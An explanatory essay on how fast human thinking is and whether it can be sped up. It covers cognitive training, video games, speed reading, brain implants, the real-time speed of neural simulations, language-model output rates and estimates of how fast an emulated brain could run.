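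But the test closely resembled the training. It measured the shortest display at which a person could still identify and locate targets, a task the speed group had practised for ten sessions. In two other trials of speed training, reaction time barely improved. *Computerized Cognitive Training with Older Adults*, a review, lists effects of 1.09 and 1.38 standard deviations on the display test in those trials, but only 0.13 and 0.27 on reaction time.

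Gains in daily life were smaller still. After five years, speed training had no statistically significant effect on the difficulty people reported with tasks such as cooking and managing money, though the result only just missed the threshold. Willis and colleagues did find that people who had extra "booster" sessions one and three years after the course gained 0.30 standard deviations on a test of everyday speed, which included looking up a telephone number and reacting to road signs. The evidence on road collisions is ambiguous. *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults* notes that people trained in speed or reasoning caused fewer collisions over six years but were in more collisions that weren't their fault, so they had no fewer collisions overall.

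ACTIVE's control group received no training or attention, which could make training look better than it is. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Training* (Wolinsky, Vander Weg and colleagues, 2013) randomised 681 people aged 50 and over and gave the control group computer crosswords instead. Training improved scores on the display test by 0.32 to 0.58 standard deviations and on other speed tests by 0.2 to 0.35, so some benefit spread beyond the trained task.

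Young people may have less to gain from speed training. People who start out slowest benefit most, according to *Working memory and processing speed training in schizophrenia*. The paper also describes a study of adults with an average age of about 22, in which speed training improved scores on speed tests similar to the training tasks. The study found no improvement in reasoning, working memory or the ability to suppress a response.

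Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, matched 2,021 ACTIVE participants to their medical insurance claims. People who had speed training and were assigned booster sessions were diagnosed with dementia at a rate 25 per cent lower than the control group. Speed training without boosters made no difference. The rate for the speed group as a whole was 13 per cent lower, which could easily be due to chance.

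Baptiste Leurent, a statistician at University College London, pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia* that only the comparisons of whole groups were properly randomised, and none was significant. People could have boosters only if they had finished at least eight of the ten original sessions, while the control group included everyone. The dropouts may already have been in worse health. In the speed group, 55 per cent of the people who didn't finish (26 of 47) were later diagnosed with dementia, compared with 40 per cent of those assigned boosters.

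A fairer comparison includes only people who finished the speed course, since chance decided which of them were offered boosters. Among these, the diagnosis rate was 19 per cent lower with boosters, but the margin of error ran from a 34 per cent reduction to no reduction. The study's public plan also did not mention boosters, an omission Coe and colleagues call an oversight, and one of the researchers owns stock in the company that sells the training software. The result deserves another trial. Even if that trial confirms it, a later diagnosis of dementia would mean that training protects the brain, not that it makes a healthy brain faster.

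### Action video games

Action games reward quick responses to unpredictable events, so they might train speed more broadly than a laboratory exercise can. Matthew Dye, Shawn Green and Daphne Bavelier made this case in *Increasing Speed of Processing With Action Video Games* (2009), reviewing evidence that players react faster on many tasks outside the games without making more mistakes. Players' reaction times were roughly a tenth shorter, equivalent to a k of about 1.1 on those tasks.

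If that were true, games would have overcome the speed-accuracy trade-off, and in the drift-diffusion model players should have a higher drift rate. Green, Alexandre Pouget and Bavelier reported in 2010 that players did have a higher drift rate. In *Action Video Games Do Not Improve the Speed of Information Processing* (2014), van Ravenzwaaij, Boekel and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect by training people. Some participants played an action game over five supervised sessions and others played a slower puzzle-like game. In the second of two experiments, a further group played nothing. All the groups improved at judging moving dots by about the same amount. Their drift rates rose because they had practised the dots task, not because of the games.

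Five sessions may be too few. Green's team had trained people for 50 hours, and Bediou (2017) called for more studies with over 30 hours of training. But a later experiment, *Comparing conventional and action video game training in visual perceptual learning*, found the same pattern. Median reaction times on a motion task fell in every group, and fell most among people who had trained on simple visual judgements instead of games.

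Comparisons between players and non-players can't show whether games improve cognition, because people who are already quick may be drawn to fast games. The gap between the two groups on cognitive tests is about 0.64 standard deviations, while training studies that give the control group another activity find an average gain of only about 0.3. Even that may be too high, because Bediou estimated that published effects are 30 per cent larger than those in all studies, including unpublished ones. *A game-factors approach to cognitive benefits from video-game training* also found a bias towards positive results. In its analysis, games that researchers chose as the control condition produced less benefit than games they chose as the treatment, although the control games were of many kinds.

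Defenders of action games have since shifted their claim from speed to learning. In *Action video game play facilitates “learning to learn”*, people trained on action games later learned new tasks faster than people trained on other games, and a larger, preregistered follow-up found the same result. People who learn a task faster reach their best time on it sooner, but that time may be no shorter than it would have been otherwise.

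### Reading and listening faster

Speed-reading courses promise to feed the brain information faster. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016), by Keith Rayner and colleagues, reviews the evidence for them. A reader's eyes rest on a word for about a quarter of a second, then jump to the next in about 30 milliseconds. Some apps try to save the time spent on jumps by flashing words one at a time in the same spot. But jumps take only about a tenth of reading time. Removing them would raise a typical reading speed of 238 words a minute to about 264, and the real gain is smaller because the brain keeps processing words while the eyes move. The apps also prevent readers from looking back at a phrase they misunderstood, which lowers comprehension.

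According to a review by Rayner and colleagues, readers can identify words only within a few letters of where they are looking, so they cannot take in whole lines at a glance, as speed-reading courses often teach. Silencing the inner voice, which courses also often teach, makes a text harder to understand. The reviewers concluded that trained speed readers are mostly skimming, which is useful when a reader needs only part of a text. In tests from the 1980s, speed readers grasped the gist of easy passages slightly better than untrained skimmers, but did no better on difficult passages or on details. A larger vocabulary and more reading practice do raise reading speed without a loss of understanding.

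Listening has more room for improvement, because the speaker sets the pace. In *Learning in double time* (2021), Dillon Murphy and colleagues had students watch recorded lectures at different speeds. Those who watched at normal speed answered about 26 of 40 questions correctly on average, compared with about 25 at 1.5 times and twice the speed, and about 22 at 2.5 times. A meta-analysis, *Increasing Video Lecture Playback Speed Can Impair Test Performance* (2025), also found a very small loss up to 1.5 times normal speed, but a moderate to large one from about double speed. It estimated that a class averaging 75 per cent would lose about 2 points at 1.5 times and about 17 at 2.5 times.

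A lecturer who speaks 150 words a minute reaches 225, 300 and 375 words a minute when played at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times normal speed. Comprehension therefore begins to suffer not far above the typical reading speed. Fast playback lets people listen faster than lecturers ordinarily speak, but only up to much the same limit as for reading.

Practice can raise that limit. Blind people who use screen readers often set them to very high speeds, and Ingo Hertrich and colleagues studied some who could follow synthetic speech at up to 22 syllables a second, more than twice the rate untrained listeners can manage. However, in the tests they only had to repeat short sentences, which is easier than learning from an hour of unfamiliar argument.

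### Electrodes, signals and messages

A brain-computer interface records neural activity and turns it into commands for a machine. The fastest ones use surgically implanted electrodes, and so far most of their users have been people with paralysis. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has presented such devices as a way to increase the bandwidth between people and computers. In 2017 Facebook announced a plan for fast typing "directly from the brain", but it later dropped the project.

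Jiang argues that these hopes confuse different meanings of bandwidth. One is the interface's recording capacity, which depends on the number of electrodes and how finely they sample. Another is the number of neural states that software can distinguish in the recording. A third is the rate at which the user can form and confirm messages. Increasing the recording capacity may do little to increase the rate of messages.

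A speech implant that Nicholas Card and colleagues described in 2024 shows how far apart these rates are. If it samples each of its 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second at 16 bits, it records about 123 million bits per second. Every 80 milliseconds the software estimates which of about 40 speech sounds the user is trying to make. These estimates carry at most 67 bits per second. In 2025 the team reported that the user, a man whose ALS had made his speech almost unintelligible, was communicating at about 56 words a minute, or 4.7 bits per second by the measure used earlier for typing.

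Doubling the number of electrodes would double the first figure and probably reduce errors, but it wouldn't give the man twice as much to say. The high capacity is still necessary. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle compares it to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to capture the few characters on a number plate. Angle works for Paradromics, which makes implants, so he has a commercial interest in high capacity, but Jiang agrees with him on this point.

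Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second in 2025 from an implant in sheep. The sheep heard sequences of tones, and software identified the tones from activity in the auditory cortex. The figure therefore measures how many neural states the device could tell apart. It can't be compared with a rate of speech, because the sheep weren't trying to communicate.

### How fast people communicate through implants

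In 2025, Kaylo Littlejohn and colleagues reported turning a paralysed woman's attempts at silent speech into a synthetic voice at 47.5 words a minute. The same year, Justin Jude and colleagues reported that two people with paralysis had typed by attempting finger movements as if on an ordinary keyboard, and the faster reached 22 words a minute.

| Method | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
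|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 |
| Speech implant (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Average typing by hand | 51 | 4.3 |
| Speech implant (Littlejohn and colleagues) | 47.5 | 4.0 |
| Typing implant (Jude and colleagues) | 22 | 1.8 |

The fastest implant in the table is about as fast as an average typist and reaches about a third of the rate of ordinary speech. That is an enormous gain for someone who can hardly speak or move, but a healthy person would communicate faster by talking. Part of the gap may come from illness, since people with failing speech muscles also attempt words slowly, so better decoders and healthier users might narrow it.

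Researchers usually test cursor implants with a grid of squares, one of which lights up as the target. They calculate the rate as

bits per second = log₂(n − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

where n is the number of squares. With 36 squares, 30 correct selections and 2 wrong ones in a minute give 2.4 bits per second. Tyler Singer-Clark and colleagues reported 2.9 bits per second in 2025, using the speech implant of the man in Card's study. Neuralink had announced 8 bits per second for its first user in 2024, a company figure from its own version of the task. That is close to what a healthy person achieves with a mouse. The numbers depend on the size of the grid, so small differences between teams mean little.

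### Whether a faster stream is waiting inside

An implant could slightly shorten some responses. In the 200-millisecond button press described earlier, the command takes 20 milliseconds to reach the hand, and the muscle takes another 30 to move the button. A device that read the command in the motor cortex and pressed the button electronically could skip both steps, cutting the response to 150 milliseconds, a k of 1.33. The real gain would be smaller because the software needs time to gather enough spikes to recognise the command. Harder choices take much longer, so saving 50 milliseconds on them would hardly matter.

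Text prediction could raise the number of words per minute much further. If a user selects "accept politely" and a language model writes a 100-word reply, the words appear far faster than anyone speaks. But the user made only one or two choices, and could have made them by tapping a screen. Such software makes people more productive without making them think faster.

An implant could greatly increase what people themselves express only if their thoughts already form quickly and only the mouth and hands slow their expression. Zheng and Meister deny that thoughts form that quickly, so they predict that an implant would offer a healthy person little more than a telephone does. They add that interfaces for disabled people need to carry only a few bits per second, and that spoken commands can often carry this much without surgery. Angle objects that people want to move a limb or see a face, and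 that a spoken command or description is a poor substitute. His objection is a good reason to build better implants for people with paralysis or blindness, but it doesn't change the estimated speed of decisions, for which he largely accepts Zheng and Meister's figures.

Jiang takes a position between the two, expecting substantial early gains from bypassing damaged nerves and tired muscles, then diminishing returns. A decoder with more electrodes might detect a word the user considered and rejected, or a movement they prepared and cancelled. Such signals help software predict what someone will do, but they don't count as communication until the person selects one and confirms it. Erin Kunz and colleagues faced this problem in 2025 when they decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying. To protect private thoughts, they had the software start decoding only after the user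 imagined a particular password. With a large vocabulary, the software got about a quarter to a half of the words wrong.

Confirmation takes time and probably passes through the serial stage. The rate that Jiang considers meaningful would therefore not reflect any stream of thought faster than that stage. His argument gives a good reason to doubt that implants will multiply the speed of human expression, but a weaker reason to doubt that faster thought occurs in the brain.

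Attempts to time inner speech have produced very different results. Thomas Landauer found in 1962 that people recite familiar sequences silently at about the same rate as aloud. In 1990 Rodney Korba asked people to solve problems in their heads and then spell out everything they had thought, and he calculated a rate equivalent to more than 4,000 words a minute. Korba's figure counts words people supplied afterwards. Someone who thinks "keys" and later explains it as "I must have left my keys in the other coat" adds nine words they may not have thought at the time.

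The letter sums offer a better clue. The final key press took equally long whether people had added two letters or five, so the extra half-second per letter must have been spent on silent counting. At least one kind of mental step is therefore slow even after subtracting the time the body takes. But counting is unusually orderly, and no similar subtraction exists for planning a route, picturing a room or forming the idea of a sentence before finding the words. Neither Zheng and Meister nor the people who hope for faster minds through implants have measured how much information such thinking carries per second without using the body.

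## How fast brain simulations and language models run today

Engineers have timed simulations of nervous systems on hardware ranging from a single chip to a supercomputer. Some simulations of a few hundred neurons run a thousand times faster than real time, while the largest, of 86 billion neurons, ran about a hundred times slower.

### One turn of the loop

Most large simulations use a model called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It ignores the neuron's branches and keeps track of a single voltage, which changes when spikes arrive and otherwise leaks back towards rest. Because it has no shape, researchers call it a point neuron. The computer updates it once per time step, now often a tenth of a millisecond:

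new voltage = old voltage × e^(−Δt/τ) + input

The voltage here is the difference from the neuron's resting voltage, Δt is the time step and τ is the membrane's time constant. If τ is 10 milliseconds and Δt is 0.1 milliseconds, each step removes about 1 per cent of the voltage and adds any input due at that step. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron spikes, its voltage resets, and it ignores all input for about 2 milliseconds.

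The computer then delivers the spikes. Each neuron has a list of its synapses, with the target, strength and delay of each. If a neuron fires at step 500 and one of its synapses has a delay of 1.5 milliseconds, the target must receive that input at step 515. In *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices*, Golosio, Villamar and colleagues (2023) hold the spikes in a queue and count the steps until each delay has passed. In *neuroAIx-Framework*, Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023) instead keep a running total of the input each neuron will receive at each of the next few dozen steps, so a burst of spikes takes up no extra memory.

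Large networks run on many processors, which have to stay synchronized because one that ran ahead could miss a spike still on its way from another. Many systems make every processor wait for the slowest one before starting the next step. Kauth and colleagues let neighbouring circuit boards get out of sync by up to the shortest synaptic delay in the network, since no spike can take effect sooner than that. Once the messages have arrived, the simulation advances one time step and the loop starts again.

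### Why speed doesn't change the result

These rules don't depend on how long the computer takes to run each step. The state of the network at step 501 depends only on its state at step 500, the spikes in transit and any input from outside. Without outside input, the starting state determines every later state, whether each step takes a microsecond or a week to compute. Random noise doesn't change this, because a simulation can draw it from a formula that gives the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed.

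Outside input removes this guarantee. A camera that takes 30 pictures per clock second gives a network running at k = 1 30 pictures per emulated second. At k = 10, the same camera gives it three per emulated second, so the network's activity will differ.

Faster hardware may also do slightly different arithmetic. Kauth and colleagues point out that a small rounding difference can make a neuron fire one step early or late, and that the difference spreads because these networks are chaotic. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) measured this effect in a simulated fruit fly, storing each neuron's state in 24 bits instead of 41 to fit the model on one chip. Only about 42 per cent of individual spikes then matched the original exactly, although the overall rise and fall of activity stayed almost identical. The compressed version is therefore a slightly different model, whatever speed it runs at.

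### The real-time factor

In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), Kurth, Senk and colleagues simulated 10 seconds of activity in a small patch of cortex. On one 128-core computer, the real-time factor (clock time divided by simulated time) was 0.67, so the run took 6.7 seconds and k was about 1.5. With two linked computers, the factor was 0.53 in the paper's table and 0.59 in its text, which puts k between 1.7 and 1.9.

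*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a simulation that finishes on time overall from one that finishes every step on time. The simulated patch of cortex produces about 25 spikes in a typical step, but more than 90 at the peaks. In Ye's fruit fly simulation, about 8 per cent of the steps in one test took longer than the tenth of a millisecond they represented, even though the run as a whole finished early. Late steps don't matter when a network runs by itself, but a simulation that controlled a robot would sometimes respond late.

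### A square millimetre of cortex

The patch of cortex that Kurth and colleagues simulated has become the standard speed test. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,169 point neurons and about 300 million synapses. In 2018 the fastest published run, on a graphics processor (GPU), still took 1.8 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

In 2019 Rhodes and colleagues ran a brain simulation at exactly real-time speed on SpiNNaker, a machine built at the University of Manchester from thousands of small processors. SpiNNaker is neuromorphic hardware, meaning its layout is based on nervous systems. Many simple units work in parallel, keep their own data close by and exchange short messages that represent spikes. *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* describes a simulation that ran at four times real-time speed on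 an experimental IBM machine. In 2023 Kauth and colleagues reached 20.36 times real-time speed with 35 FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. At that speed, their standard simulation of 15 minutes of biological time would take about 44 seconds.

Kauth and colleagues also found what limited the machine's speed. When they shrank the network to 77 neurons, a thousandth of its size, the 35 boards reached only 33.78 times life speed, or about 3 microseconds per step, compared with 4.9 for the full network. Most of each step must therefore be spent on work that hardly depends on the number of neurons, chiefly exchanging the messages that keep the boards synchronised. A single board, which didn't need to synchronise with others, ran the tiny network at 124 times life speed.

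### Chips that imitate neurons directly

*The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* describes the BrainScaleS chips as a physical replica of a network of neurons, which runs without a loop that solves equations. Each neuron is an electrical circuit, and the voltage on a capacitor represents the voltage across a membrane. As in a living cell, the circuit's time constant is its capacitance multiplied by its resistance. *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing* explains that small capacitances and comparatively large currents make these circuits a thousand times faster than biological neurons, so a time constant of 10 milliseconds becomes 10 microseconds. An earlier generation of the hardware ran ten thousand times faster than biology, which reduced the same time constant to 1 microsecond, according to *Accelerated Physical Emulation of Bayesian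 Inference in Spiking Neural Networks*.

*A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* reports that the newer chip holds only 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses. That is 256 synapses per neuron, while the patch of cortex needs nearly 4,000. The physics of the circuits determines their speed, much as it does for nerve cells, so an operator can't pause or slow the network as freely as a program. Because of electrical noise, no two runs match exactly. Any outside input also has to arrive a thousand times faster than it would in life.

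### The fruit fly, and two kinds of speed-up

The standard simulated patch of cortex has random connections, drawn to match average statistics. For the fruit fly, researchers have a connectome, a map of which neurons actually connect. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) simulated the whole fly brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips. The model has about 140,000 neurons and 15 million connections, after merging synapses that link the same two cells.

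The paper gives its speed-ups relative to Brian 2, a widely used simulator that runs on ordinary computers. Brian 2 is itself slower than a living fly, taking 4.4 seconds per biological second in the easiest test and 14 in the hardest. The speed-up over Brian 2 is therefore much larger than the speed-up over life:

| Test | Time step | Compared with Brian 2 | Compared with life |
|---|---|---|---|
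| Tasting sugar | 1 ms | 356 times faster | 81 times faster |
| Tasting sugar | 0.1 ms | 82 times faster | 19 times faster |
| All neurons firing 40 times a second | 1 ms | 2.9 times faster | 4.8 times slower |
| All neurons firing 40 times a second | 0.1 ms | 2.4 times faster | 5.8 times slower |

The sugar test runs so fast because stimulating about 20 taste neurons activates only about 0.3 per cent of the brain. With 0.1-millisecond steps, the chips slowed to about real time when every neuron fired five times a second. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (Rosen, Gaurav and Yi, 2026) reports a similar comparison for a worm with 302 neurons. Its simulation ran 514 to 1,211 times faster than the same model in a program called NEURON, but that ratio alone doesn't show whether it ran faster than the living worm's nervous system.

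In October 2026, Ye described a larger model, of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, that runs on one inexpensive FPGA. It has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. With images of handwritten digits as input, simulating 100 milliseconds of fly time took 87 milliseconds on average and at most 93. A completely white image caused more activity, and simulating 100 milliseconds then took 108 milliseconds, slightly slower than real time.

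### From mouse cortex to 86 billion neurons

In November 2025, a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to the Allen Institute, which supplied the biological data, the model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, so it can calculate voltages along the neuron's branches. Anton Arkhipov, a team member, told GeekWire that simulating one second of biological activity took no more than 32 seconds. He added that models with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

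Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, prioritized size over detail. They simulated 86 billion point neurons, about as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second, and 118.8 seconds at 30, which is about 1/120 of real-time speed.

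| Network | Neurons | Synapses or connections | Level of detail | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-2 | 512 | 131,072 | Point neurons as circuits | 1 analogue chip | 0.001 |
| Patch of cortex (Kauth and colleagues) | 77,169 | 300 million | Point neurons | 35 FPGAs | 0.049 |
| Patch of cortex (Kurth and colleagues) | 77,169 | 300 million | Point neurons | 2 conventional computers | 0.53–0.59 |
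| Fly brain (Wang and colleagues) | 140,000 | 15 million | Point neurons, mapped wiring | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.054–5.8 |
| Fly brain and nerve cord (Ye) | 166,700 | 25.6 million | Point neurons, mapped wiring | 1 FPGA | 0.87 on average, 1.08 under heavy input |
| Mouse cortex | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Fugaku | up to 32 |
| Human-sized network (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 |

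The range for the fly simulation on Loihi 2 applies to time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues used 1-millisecond steps, so their simulation needed a tenth as many per second of biological time.

### Why the large models are slow

The number of spikes delivered to synapses gives a rough measure of the work. Each spike in the patch of cortex reaches nearly 4,000 synapses, so 25 spikes per step make about a billion deliveries per biological second. At 20 times biological speed, each of the 35 boards handles some 570 million deliveries per wall-clock second. The human-sized network, whose neurons fire 7 times a second, makes about 335 trillion deliveries per biological second. Simulating that second takes 65 seconds on 14,012 GPUs, so each GPU handles around 370 million deliveries per wall-clock second.

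The chips in the two systems therefore deliver spikes at broadly similar rates, although the FPGA system runs about 1,300 times faster relative to biological time. Most of that difference arises because each FPGA simulates only about 2,200 neurons, while each GPU simulates about six million.

Using more chips would give each chip less to compute, but the chips would spend more of their time exchanging messages. Kauth and colleagues found that adding boards made their simulation faster, but the speedup was much less than proportional to the number of boards. Engineering estimates are needed to judge how far this approach could go with a human brain.

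Moving data is usually a bigger obstacle than arithmetic, because updating a point neuron takes only a few multiplications. Ye calculated that fetching and storing the state of every fly neuron at each step would need about 17 gigabytes of memory traffic per second, nearly seven times what the board's external memory could supply. Ye therefore used the 24-bit format, which let all the neurons fit into the small, fast memory on the chip. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes simulations at the scale of the human brain, also identifies memory and communication as the bottleneck.

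Reducing the firing rate would speed up the human-sized network only modestly. Between 7 and 15 spikes a second, each extra spike per neuron added about 1.7 seconds to the time needed to simulate one biological second. If that trend continued down to zero spikes, the simulation would still need more than 50 seconds. This extrapolation rests on only two measurements, but it suggests that most of the computing time at 7 spikes a second went on work that the computers do whether or not neurons fire.

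Simulating each neuron in more detail also multiplies the work. A neuron with 300 compartments needs 300 linked voltage updates instead of one, and many of those compartments have several kinds of ion channel, each with its own equations. Ten million such neurons have three billion compartments, which is why the mouse cortex simulation needs a supercomputer even though it has far fewer neurons than the human-sized network.

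### What the models leave out

None of these programs is a working emulation of a mind. The patch of cortex has no eyes, body or task. A constant current replaced all input from the rest of the brain in the run by Kauth and colleagues. The mouse model can't learn, because its synapses never change. Arkhipov also told GeekWire that it lacks neuromodulators such as dopamine and has only a crude version of the senses. He stressed that a model can run well on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong.

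The human-sized network resembles a human brain mainly in its number of neurons. Brain scans can't show individual synapses, so Lu and colleagues used scans of one person to estimate how strongly regions connect, then chose the connections between neurons at random. Neurons in the cortex received 1,000 inputs on average, while a real one may receive 10,000. Four-fifths of the neurons were in the cerebellum and received 100 inputs each. The model had no synaptic delays or learning.

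The team adjusted the model until its simulated scanner signals matched the person's own, reaching an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. This is less impressive than it sounds because the team adjusted the model to produce that match. In a stricter test, they fitted only the visual input region and let activity spread from there while the person looked at pictures. The average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53.

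The fly models come closest to the minimum standard for an emulation, because they include nearly every neuron and follow measured wiring. Ye notes that networks built from the fly's connectome have correctly predicted which neurons drive feeding in response to taste. But Ye's model and the one on Loihi 2 use the same equations and 1.8-millisecond delay for every kind of neuron, and their connections don't change with experience. Ye's model classified 87 per cent of handwritten digits correctly, but only with a separate program trained to interpret its activity. A simple classifier applied directly to the pixels does about as well, so the score is weak evidence that the simulated fly sees as a fly would.

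### Language models at several speeds

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, don't simulate a brain, but companies already sell the same model at different speeds. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6. It described the mode as the same model with up to 2.5 times the output speed, and charged six times the normal price. The mode increases throughput, the rate at which the model produces text, but doesn't necessarily reduce latency, the wait before the first word.

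A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. If the normal service produces 40 tokens a second, it writes 30 words a second, or 11 times the rate of ordinary speech at 160 words a minute. At 2.5 times that speed, it writes 75 words a second, or 28 times the rate of speech. Different hardware can make a larger difference. The chip company Cerebras has advertised about 3,000 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. That is over 800 times the rate of speech. On GPUs, the same model typically runs at a few hundred tokens a second or less. In February 2026, OpenAI also released a coding model on Cerebras chips that runs at more than 1,000 tokens a second, but it was a smaller version of the company's main coding model, so part of its speed came from needing less computation.

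Memory speed limits language models much as it limits brain simulations. To write one token, a computer has to read the numbers that make up the model. If these fill 70 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3,500 gigabytes a second, one user can get at most about 50 tokens a second. A company can use each reading to serve many customers at once, which lowers the price but usually slows each customer's text. Cerebras keeps the numbers in memory on the chip, as Ye did with the fly. In another technique, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, which yields more tokens per reading without changing the quality of the text.

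Tokens per second is a poor measure of the speed of thought, because a token is only a unit of text. A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for a token that completes a stock phrase as for one that settles a difficult sum. The same sentence can take several times as many tokens in Burmese as in English, though the thought is the same. Many models also write out long working before they answer, so two models that produce tokens at the same speed can take very different times to reply. At 100 tokens a second, a model that uses 5,000 tokens of working takes 50 seconds to begin its answer, while one that needs only 500 takes five.

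A language model also has no speed-up factor k in the sense that an emulation would, because none of its steps corresponds to a millisecond in a brain. The factor of 2.5 for Anthropic's fast mode compares the model's speed in that mode with its normal speed. Comparing the model with a person would require timing both on the same task, and the ratio would vary by task.

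## How fast an emulated human brain could run

Estimates of how fast an emulated human brain could run range from roughly human speed to more than a million times faster. The high estimates come from comparing the speeds of single parts, such as a neuron and a transistor, while the low ones come from working out what a whole machine would have to do in each time step.

### Neurons against chips

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares neurons, which peak at about 200 spikes a second, with a processor that runs at two billion cycles a second, ten million times the neurons' peak rate. He also compares axons, which carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, with optical links, which carry them at the speed of light, about 2.5 million times the top axon speed. He lists these as advantages of digital hardware, not as forecasts of how fast an emulation would run.

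The economist Robin Hanson used signal speeds to set an upper limit on k. In *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he gives 0.5 to 120 metres per second for human nerve fibres and about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second, for signals on a circuit board. The circuit board signals are therefore about one million to 300 million times faster. That range would be the limit on k if signal delay were the only constraint and the machine were the size of a brain, though a machine half as wide could run twice as fast.

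The lower end of Hanson's range matters more than the upper end. An emulation has to shorten every delay by the same factor, so the fastest fibres set the limit. But 120 metres per second is the speed of signals in the thickest nerves in the body. Van Blooijs and colleagues timed long-range brain connections in adults at 3 to 6 metres per second, including synaptic delays. Those speeds would put the limit for these connections at a speedup of 25 million times or more.

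A machine also has to compute each signal before sending it. Hanson notes that a real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could emulate one firing in the time of 10,000 switches, or 15 billionths of a second, k would be about 1.3 million. The 10,000 is only Hanson's example, and ordinary chips are much slower than these circuits. On a chip that runs at three billion cycles a second, 10,000 cycles take 3.3 microseconds, and k falls to about 6,000. Even that figure assumes that each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has its own processor, which never waits for data from memory or from another processor.

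### One hundred microseconds, divided by k

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, posted on the AI and reasoning forum LessWrong, starts from the whole machine and arrives at a k of about 5. The news aggregator PulseAugur lists its author only by the username djbinder. The author wrote the memo with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and says the appendices, which contain the hardware estimates, are mostly the model's work. The numbers therefore need checking, but anyone can redo most of the arithmetic by hand.

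The memo assumes a more detailed neuron than the point neurons in most large simulations. Each one has five linked compartments, and in each compartment the computer calculates the sodium and potassium currents that produce a spike, using equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The time step is 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 microseconds of biological time. An emulation running at speed-up k therefore has

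100 ÷ k microseconds

of clock time for each step, and every chip has to finish before the next step begins.

The machine consists of about 20,000 H100s, chips made by Nvidia that AI companies have bought in large numbers since 2023. Each H100 looks after 4.3 million neurons. Updating one neuron takes about 345 arithmetic operations, and the chip can do about 130 trillion operations a second at low precision, so the updates take

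(4,300,000 × 345) ÷ 130 trillion per second ≈ 11 microseconds

At k = 5, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds after the neuron updates for synapses and messages between chips. At k = 10, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to finish the neuron updates. At k = 100, it lasts 1 microsecond, about the time one message takes to make a round trip across the network.

Memory determines the number of chips. The brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the computer has to store the strength, recent history and target of each one. With the extra data needed for long-term learning, the total is about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing it all would take about 44,000 of them. The memo's lower figure of 20,000 assumes that the weakest synapses are deleted, though no one has shown that this is harmless in a detailed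 brain model. Its full range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips.

The estimate also depends on event-driven updating. If the computer updated every synapse at every step, it would have to read so much data that the memory of nine million H100s could barely deliver it in real time. Nearly all of those updates would be unnecessary, since most synapses receive a spike only every second or so. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how far its state has drifted since the last spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 operations per second for constant updating. The method doesn't reduce the computation needed for neurons, because their voltages change continuously.

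### Changing the assumptions

The 11-microsecond figure depends heavily on the neuron model and the number of chips. The table gives the highest k possible if all the computing time went to neuron updates.

| Change to the memo's assumptions | Neuron updates per step | Highest k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 µs | 9 |
| Chips reach half their peak speed | 23 µs | 4 |
| 10,000 chips | 23 µs | 4 |
| 40,000 chips | 6 µs | 18 |
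| 300 compartments per neuron | 680 µs | 0.15 |
| Point neurons (40 operations per ms) | 0.13 µs | 760 |

The cheapest version of the machine, with 10,000 chips, couldn't reach k = 5 because each chip would have twice as many neurons to update. Chips with more memory would have the same drawback unless they also calculated faster. The level of detail matters most. The last two rows differ by a factor of about 5,000, and neuroscientists don't know which is closer to what a faithful emulation would need.

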